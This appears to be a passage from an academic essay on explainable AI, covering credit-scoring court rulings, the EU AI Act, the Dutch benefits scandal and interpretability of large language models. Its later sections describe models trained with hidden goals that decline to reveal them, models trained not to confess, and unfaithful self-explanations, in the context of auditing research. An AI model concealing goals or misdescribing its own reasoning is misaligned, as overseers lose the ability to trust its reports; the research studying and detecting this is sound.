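Some of what colleagues record is evidence rather than causal explanation. "Eight of the last ten clients paid the recommended price" is a reason to believe that the price is good, but it doesn't show why the model chose that price or why the clients paid it. In the 1960s the philosopher Carl Hempel divided why-questions into requests for an explanation and requests for grounds to believe something. When the seller asks "Why should I trust this price?" before she loses the bid, she is asking for grounds to believe. Much of what social transparency offers is evidence of this kind. It may be more useful to her than an explanation, but she should judge it by how well it predicts the right price.

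Philosophers who write about explainable AI have mostly focused on the person seeking an explanation. Carlos Zednik argued in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) that people in different roles ask different questions about a machine-learning system and need different kinds of answer. Andrés Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), wanted the field to aim for understanding, which he thought people could gain from approximations that are not strictly true. Both papers support the critics' view that a good explanation depends on its audience. But in both, the audience is still trying to understand the model or its decisions, so neither gives much support to the further claim that colleagues and employers belong in the explanation.

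Adapting an explanation to a different audience doesn't necessarily change what it explains. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a partly self-driving car that doesn't slow down for a cyclist. Investigators would need a detailed record of the car's decision process, while the driver only needs to know that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist, so that she can brake. Both explain the same event at different levels of detail. Why the manufacturer released a car that misses cyclists is a different question, and no amount of detail about the car's software would fully answer it.

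### Three questions about one refusal

Further details of the invented loan application show how different the questions can be. The applicant wanted to buy a van for a delivery contract. The model estimated her chance of default at 31%, and the lender refuses anyone above 25% unless a manager signs an exception. Her record includes a £6,000 debt that belongs to a stranger with the same name. Without that debt, the model's estimate would have been 22%.

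| Question | Information that answers it | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model give her 31%? | The debts in her record and her eight months in the job raised the figure | Whoever built or runs the model |
| Why did the lender refuse her? | The risk committee had set a 25% cut-off, and the loan officer didn't ask for an exception | The lender |
| Why did she lose the delivery contract? | A credit register had mixed up two people, and the lender's appeals desk took six weeks to reopen the case | Nobody has all of it |

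An accurate feature attribution answers only the first question. The committee's minutes answer part of the second but not the first, since the model would have produced 31% whatever the committee decided. Neither covers the mix-up at the register or the six-week wait.

An accurate explanation of the model can also help someone find a mistake outside it. If the lender tells the applicant that £6,000 of debt raised her score, she will probably notice that she doesn't owe it. To show that she was refused the loan because of this mistake, she needs the model's score for her without the debt (22%) and the lender's cut-off (25%).

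Much of the dispute disappears once each side says what it is explaining. Critics are right that a SHAP chart doesn't explain the lender's refusal, and defenders can accept this while still holding, correctly, that the committee's minutes don't explain the model's score. Whether explainable AI researchers should study lenders as well as models is then mostly a question of how to divide the work.

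But people rarely ask such precise questions. "Why was I refused?" could mean any of the three, and whoever replies can choose which one to answer. Martens and colleagues point out that even data scientists experienced in causal inference have trouble separating causes inside a model from causes in the world, so we can hardly expect a loan applicant to notice which one she has received. A lender that doesn't want to discuss its cut-off can send her a chart of the model's inputs. A company that sells scores and doesn't want to discuss its model can tell her that the lender made the decision. Both replies would be true, but either could create what Martens and colleagues call an illusion of accountability.

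A reasonable rule is that each party should answer the question that only it can answer. The developer would then have to account for the score, including what it measures and which data went into it, and the lender for the refusal. The third question is harder to assign because the register, the lender and the developer each hold only part of the information, and an ombudsman or a court may have to put it together.

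### SCHUFA and the missing explanation

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the second kind of reply, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information to its customers, who made the decisions.

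The reply mattered because it affected who had to give OQ information under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ this information about its scoring. The lender might have owed it, but the CJEU noted that a lender in this position generally doesn't have it.

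The judges closed this gap by treating the score itself as a decision whenever it plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. They relied on the referring German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, observed that it was less clear whether a SCHUFA score counts as a decision than whether the case met the other conditions, and that the judges settled the point through this description of how lenders behave.

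Both sides of the explainable AI debate can find some support in this reasoning. The CJEU decided who had to explain by looking at how organisations behave, because no analysis of SCHUFA's model could have shown that banks nearly always follow its scores. But OQ gains a right to information about the scoring, so the explanation itself is still about the algorithm.

The ruling also makes a developer's duty depend on its customers. Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores, while officers at another review each case and approve 40% of such applicants. The same score determines the result only at the first bank. The judgment sets no percentage, so the duty is uncertain for banks that fall between these two. A scoring company therefore has some reason to emphasise how independently its customers decide.

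### An explanation of a €10 phone contract

The second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, CK, on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the company had assessed her, it said it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. The information it sent also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

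An expert for the Viennese court said CK would need at least her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system would not excuse the company from explaining it. The judges suggested that the Viennese court might accept a statement of how much different data about CK would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanation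 that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

This is a legal version of the combined standard for judging explanations. "Actually applied" requires the explanation to be faithful, and the intelligibility requirement means the reader must be able to understand it. The judges also said the explanation's purpose was to let CK express her view on the decision and contest it. A developer would fail this standard by sending her the complete code, or by sending a clear and reassuring account of a calculation that never took place.

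A company can abuse a counterfactual that is given alone, as the lender did when it told a woman about her income and left out her sex. CK couldn't detect such an omission by reading the explanation. To find it, somebody has to compare the explanation with the model, and the company may say that this would expose its trade secrets.

The CJEU therefore decided that a company can't settle that question for itself. If it thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The judgment also rules out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied people access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. This compromise is sensible, but it depends on authorities and judges who can tell whether a summary matches a model. Judging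 by the evidence on feature attributions, even experts may find that difficult.

### Article 86 and the lender's procedure

The two rulings cover decisions that a score largely determines. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person makes a real choice with a model's help. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems for assessing people's credit. A person significantly affected by such a decision, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the organisation to explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

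This is the clearest sign that legislators accept part of the critics' case. The organisation that used the system, not the developer, must give the explanation, and the explanation must cover a procedure in which the system has a role. The lender might tell the invented loan applicant that the model estimated a 31% chance of default, that the lender's limit was 25%, and that the officer saw no grounds for an exception.

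But that answer leaves out why the model gave her 31%. A lender could describe the system's role accurately without knowing the reason, particularly if it bought the score from another company. If the officer has real discretion, the score may not play a determining role, and the scoring company can then argue that it owes her nothing under the GDPR either. The gap that the CJEU closed in OQ's case could reopen. Much depends on whether courts treat the reasons for a score as one of the "main elements" of the decision. If they don't, a wider notion of explanation would have allowed a vendor to avoid disclosing its model, as defenders of algorithm-centred research have reason to fear.

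It is also not entirely clear when people could start using Article 86, but the right appears to have applied from 2 August 2026, as originally planned. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary of the amendments, lists eleven changes, none of them to Article 86. *Article 113*, which sets the Act's timetable, still gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and its exceptions don't mention Article 86.

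However, the amended timetable postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and for the category that includes credit scoring, they apply only from 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that no such system is legally high-risk until then, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could reply that legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to. A court may have to choose between these readings.

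Article 26 requires organisations to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, but that duty also starts in December 2027. Even if the right to an explanation already exists, some people who could use it before then won't know that a model was involved.

### The people decided about

Research on both sides mostly studies people who operate AI systems, such as sellers, analysts, clinicians and developers. The studies of the pricing and security tools measured how many employees used the tools, and the clients who received the prices hardly appear. This suggests a harsher criticism, that both camps help organisations use AI but offer little to the people those organisations make decisions about.

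In *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy*, Stamboliev (2023) develops a version of it from a Dutch scandal. Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch tax authorities used a self-learning algorithm to build risk profiles for detecting childcare benefits fraud. The system penalised people who were not Dutch or who had a second nationality. The authorities wrongly demanded money from thousands of parents and other carers, some of whom fell into poverty, divorced, lost custody of their children or killed themselves. The government resigned over the affair.

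Many scholars concluded that the authorities should have made the algorithm transparent to the officials who used it. Stamboliev objects that this turns a problem of political power into a technical one, lets computer scientists decide what needs explaining, and leaves the families with few ways to resist the system. She would keep explainable AI, but she thinks people also need help understanding and challenging the institutions that use algorithms. She calls this postcritical AI literacy.

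The three questions help to show where she is right. Why the system flagged a family is a question about the model, and part of the answer was nationality. Why the authorities demanded repayment is a question about officials and their rules. The answer to why families were ruined includes the size of the demands and the lack of anyone who would listen. A risk score cannot itself take money from people, so even a perfect explanation of the algorithm would have left most of the harm unexplained.

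The usual proposals from human-centred research wouldn't have done much better. If officials had been able to read each other's reasons for accepting the system's warnings, and most of them shared the same suspicions, they might only have become more confident. A record of those reasons would have been valuable to the families and their lawyers, but Ehsan and colleagues designed social transparency for co-workers.

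Defenders of explanation can fairly reply that some methods, such as counterfactual explanations, have always been meant for the people subject to the decisions. Explaining the algorithm doesn't give these people power, but it can give them evidence to use in court. A parent who could prove that the system would not have flagged her if she had held only Dutch citizenship would have had strong evidence of discrimination. Without any account of the model, she would have had to persuade a court that nationality mattered while the authorities kept the system secret.

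An explanation of a single case might not have been enough, though. Suppose the authorities had truthfully told 1,000 families that an inconsistency in their forms had raised their risk scores. No family could have seen from its own letter that the same inconsistency raised dual nationals' scores twice as much. Journalists, auditors or a group of families could find that out by comparing many cases, if they had the data. Researchers in both camps share this weakness because they mostly design explanations for one reader and one decision.

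The history of CK's case supports Stamboliev's point about power. An Austrian federal court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't told her enough. The company provided nothing more, and the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling because they thought it had already complied. CK went back to court, and the CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after she first won. The case then returned to Vienna. Few people would fight that long over a €10 phone contract, and someone whom a benefits office has pushed into debt may not be able to.

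It is less clear that AI literacy is the remedy. A parent who didn't owe the money already knew that the authorities were wrong. A better understanding of AI would probably have helped her less than a lawyer, a deadline for officials to answer, and a court willing to stop the demands in the meantime. Literacy may do more good in the long run, by helping voters and journalists ask about such systems before they cause harm.

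Researchers could test which information helps people who face such decisions. With a lender's cooperation, they could randomly assign refused applicants to four groups, which would receive the reasons for the score, the reasons for the lender's decision, both, or both plus help from an adviser. All four groups would have to receive whatever the law requires. Independent reviewers would check every file for errors such as the stranger's debt. The main results would be the share of wrongly refused applicants who got the decision reversed and how long it took. If the adviser made far more difference than either kind of explanation, that would suggest applicants mainly lack the means to act on what they are told.

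## Does the critique hold for large language models?

The critique began with tools that return a price, a score or an alert. A large language model returns text, and anyone can ask it to explain its output. It also has far more parameters than a credit model, and the company that built it often keeps them private. Ehsan and Riedl (2024) argue in *Explainable AI Reloaded* that these differences strengthen the case against algorithm-centred explanation.

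### A summary with an extra dimension

In February 2023, a high-school pupil whom Ehsan and Riedl call Nadeem asked whether he could use ChatGPT for his homework. His friends had told him it could summarise papers and books. Ehsan, who is related to him, first tried it on a paper of his own, the one about Kuro and Atlas. The summary read well, but ChatGPT had made up the authors' names and the publication details. It also gave the paper's framework three dimensions (social, technical and cultural) when it has only two, a mistake Ehsan nearly missed even though the paper was his own.

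Ehsan and Riedl think that opening up the model wouldn't have helped. Ehsan couldn't inspect ChatGPT's parameters, and there would have been too many to make sense of anyway. Even if researchers had worked out what activates "neuron #2142", Nadeem couldn't have used that to judge a summary. Ehsan and Riedl conclude that explanations should come from outside the model, for example by showing what other people did with its outputs or where its developers' assumptions fail. They also suggest breaking a question into smaller ones that are easier to check, so that if ChatGPT gets the authors wrong, Nadeem has a reason to distrust the rest.

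This argument combines claims about access, scale and usefulness, and some of them could be true while others are false. A company could give inspectors access to its model without making it any easier to understand, and researchers who understood a model well might still learn nothing useful to Nadeem.

"Around the model" is also ambiguous. Someone who asks ChatGPT a series of smaller questions is still studying the model, though from outside, as LIME does. Showing what colleagues did adds information about people, so only this approach widens the system boundary. It doesn't suit Nadeem very well, because he is doing his homework alone.

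### Access

The public can't inspect the weights of the services that Ehsan and Riedl list, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but Anthropic's researchers can look inside Claude. Anyone with enough computing power can also download and inspect an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights.

Outsiders can also explain a good deal about a model without access to its weights. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an AI agent looks for odd behaviour in a language model and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was asked to explain a short animation script. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the output of the instruction randomNum(10, 2) as whole numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The input names "max" and "min" apparently caused the mistake, since it appeared in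 only one of 30 responses after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

That is an explanation of the model, and the agent found it without looking inside. A full investigation of this kind cost about $1 to $2. So researchers without access to the weights can still study models rather than people, although they are limited in what they can find out.

### Scale

The claim about scale is that a large language model is too big and complex for anyone to interpret usefully. Mechanistic interpretability is the main attempt to disprove this. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in roughly three steps.

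1. They looked for internal parts with a recognisable meaning. Single neurons are poor candidates because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the model, made of 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at any time. To label a feature, they read passages of text that activate it.

2. They traced how the active features affected one another and the output. When the model had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Together with features for capitals, these favoured the answer "Austin". There was also a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model partly used a shortcut. The full diagram was much larger, and the researchers removed minor links and grouped similar features by hand.

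3. They intervened in the original model, because the diagram only describes the substitute. They suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". That is what should happen if the model really used the state as an intermediate step.

The Dallas example shows that Ehsan and Riedl overstated the case when they wrote that even if we opened the black box, "we will not understand what we see". But scale is still a serious obstacle. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. An academic paper has thousands of words, and according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), it took people a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen.

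### How a model added 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Lindsey and colleagues found that it did so along parallel paths. One path estimated that the sum was near 92, and another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The answer, 95, is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They also traced how it had produced 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before. The answer described the method children learn at school, but the model had used a different one.

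An intervention supports the traced account. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active when the model completed a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To get the year, the model had to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The account is incomplete, though. In the original sum, suppressing the features for the 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, as if the model had added 6 to 6, but it gave 91.

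A self-explanation is a language model's account of its own output. The model's explanation of how it added was plausible but unfaithful. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data and separately developed its method of adding during training, so nothing would make the two match. This one sum shows that a fluent and sensible self-explanation can be wrong, but not how often this happens. The reasoning that many models write out before they answer can also misdescribe how they reached the answer.

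The addition example is awkward for some human-centred research. Naveed and colleagues say an explanation should be "good enough" from the user's point of view, and an explanation that describes carrying the 1 would easily meet that standard.

Self-explanations may improve with training. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models got substantially better at this, including on prompts from a source not used in training. Training them to write open-ended explanations had mixed results. So far, progress is clearest on yes-or-no questions that someone could check by making the edit.

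A user who only wants to know whether 95 is right can't tell from either account of the method, because a false explanation can come with a correct answer, as it did here, and a true one with a wrong answer. The false explanation is more useful to her, because she can carry the 1 on paper and confirm the total. The true one, "near 92 and ending in 5", gives her no easy way to check the 92. This fits the earlier suggestion that explanations help people most when they make an answer easy to check. A developer who wants to know which sums the model will get wrong needs the true explanation, and the school method would mislead him.

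### Usefulness

Neuron #2142 is easy to criticise, but the same study has a finding much closer to Nadeem's problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku contains features that push it by default towards replying that it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. A familiar name can still switch off the default when the model has stored little else about the person, and the model then produces a made-up answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced a real case of this, in which the model was asked to name a paper by a particular author, and they also caused the error deliberately. When they switched on the "known answer" features, the model answered that Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays chess.

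Nadeem could use advice based on this, such as to check answers most carefully when he asks about somebody who is only slightly famous. A developer might even use the features to trigger a warning beside the answer. It would take an experiment with pupils to find out whether either would help them catch mistakes.

A broader test by Karvonen and colleagues is less encouraging. They showed an AI agent a language model's response and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Some agents could use one of three tools that describe a model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions, whether the agent came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The tools usually identified both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's descriptions included such a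 connection in only 0.6% of cases.

This test excluded methods that intervene in the model, because they could come close to running the experiment whose result the agent was supposed to predict. It therefore left out the step that gave Lindsey and colleagues their best evidence. It also used agents rather than people deciding whether to trust a summary. Even so, the result suggests that knowing what is active inside a model may help very little in predicting what it will do. This supports Ehsan and Riedl's claim about usefulness, which is the strongest of the three for ordinary users.

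### The auditor's question

The best reply to the critique is that some people need to know about the model itself. A safety auditor may have to find out whether a model pursues a goal that its developer didn't intend and its answers don't reveal. Users' comments could alert her to strange outputs, but they can't show that the model would behave well in situations nobody has tried.

Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to have such a goal. It tried to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, by catering to their supposed quirks, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked directly, but the features that represented the quirks were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model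 answered "Chocolate", but it answered "vegetables" when the researchers suppressed these features.

Anthropic had planted that goal, so the example doesn't show that an auditor would find an unknown one. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger detection experiment in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods of training the models not to confess.

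An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and that audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
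| A second AI writes varied prompts that make the model produce the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools worked entirely from outside the model, but tools that used its internals helped in some cases. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. They made hardly any difference on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour.

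The auditor's question was about the model, as defenders of algorithm-centred research say, but the best way to answer it was to work around the model, as Ehsan and Riedl recommend. However, this was the first kind of working around, and it involved no information about colleagues or employers.

*Pando* (2026) warns that comparisons like this are easy to get wrong. A tool that reads a model's internals may look useful only because the auditor hadn't questioned the model well enough. *Pando* found that when models explained themselves truthfully, questioning them worked at least as well as every internal method. But auditors need internal methods least when models are truthful, since they worry most about models that aren't.

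An auditor also should not be very reassured when an internal method finds nothing. Lindsey and colleagues say their method would quite probably miss an important problem. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the kinds of tools that failed their test had worked on planted behaviours, so success in an experiment like AuditBench may not carry over to behaviours that nobody planted.

### Who reads the findings?

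Human-centred researchers can answer that auditors also have to interpret what a tool shows them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which produced accurate clues in separate tests often didn't help the agent meant to use them. The agent might use the tool too little, fail to tell clues from noise, or fail to turn the clues into a good guess. A seller can have the same trouble with a correct SHAP chart.

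Lindsey and colleagues concede much of this point. They say their raw diagrams were not particularly useful until they built an interactive display for exploring them, and write that "interpretability is ultimately a human project".

Increasingly, however, the first reader is another AI. Karvonen and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues both had AI agents use the tools. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looked for planted flaws in medical models by running them on inputs it chose. AI auditors make large experiments practical. AuditBench needed 896 audits for each set of tools, far too many for a team of human experts. But these results can't show what a regulator or a hospital's safety officer would conclude from the same evidence, and if an AI writes the audit report, that person also needs some reason to believe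 it.

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) uses a control that would be useful in studies of human readers. In one condition, the auditor gets normal-looking evidence about a model's internals that belongs to a different case. If auditors do just as well with the wrong evidence, they can't be learning much from the content of the right evidence. Comparing a real explanation with an empty one follows the same logic.

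### When the model acts

The other half of the counter-reply is that a model's behaviour depends on how people set it up. In another of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a language model was supposed to use a software tool on a file, but the file was missing and the model invented a file name. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company typically writes for a model, told it to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. Researchers might be able to trace how the rule had this effect inside the model, but they couldn't learn from it why somebody had written the rule or why nobody had noticed the problem.

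Such questions matter more for agents, which use tools and carry out a task in many steps. *From Features to Actions* (2026) argues that an explanation of an agent should cover its whole run, including the tools it used and how the state of the task changed, not only how inputs influenced a single prediction. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) proposes explaining an agent's actions, uncertainty and coordination, and letting users decide which explanations they see and when.

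Suppose the company with the $100 price replaces its pricing tool with an agent. The agent searches the client's file, asks a second agent for the lowest price the company allows, and emails the client a quote for $100. The client refuses. A seller had left a note that this client never pays more than $90, but she filed it under the client's old name, so the agent didn't find it. A record of the run would show the failed search, but a feature attribution for the $100 quote would not.

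Unlike the older pricing tool, the language model would have had the note as an input if the search had worked, and an explanation of its output could have included it. Ehsan and Riedl write that AI systems are limited by their training data and so, by construction, can't take account of what happens outside the black box. That isn't true of language models that search current documents, which they describe in the same paper. When companies connect models to their files and messages, some of the knowledge that critics wanted to show beside the model's explanation becomes input to the model, and algorithm-centred researchers can study its effect directly.

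But a company's files may not record why managers let the agent send quotes without approval, or who is responsible when one of its quotes loses a client. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues for accountability at the level of the whole system. It also warns against relying on conversations with an AI to explain its behaviour, because the explanation depends on the questions the user asks. Two managers who question the same agent about the same lost client could get different accounts.

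AuditBench couldn't test how useful this wider information is, because all of its planted faults were in the model. A fairer test would plant some faults in the model and others in its surroundings, such as a badly worded system prompt or an approval step that staff routinely skip. The human auditors could all question the model. One group would also get findings about the model's internals, a second would get findings about a different model's internals, and a third would get the company's records of how it set up and supervised the system.

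If the internal findings helped auditors find faults in the model and the records helped them find other faults, an audit would need both. If the genuine findings helped no more than findings from the wrong model, Ehsan and Riedl's doubts about usefulness would apply to auditors as well as pupils.
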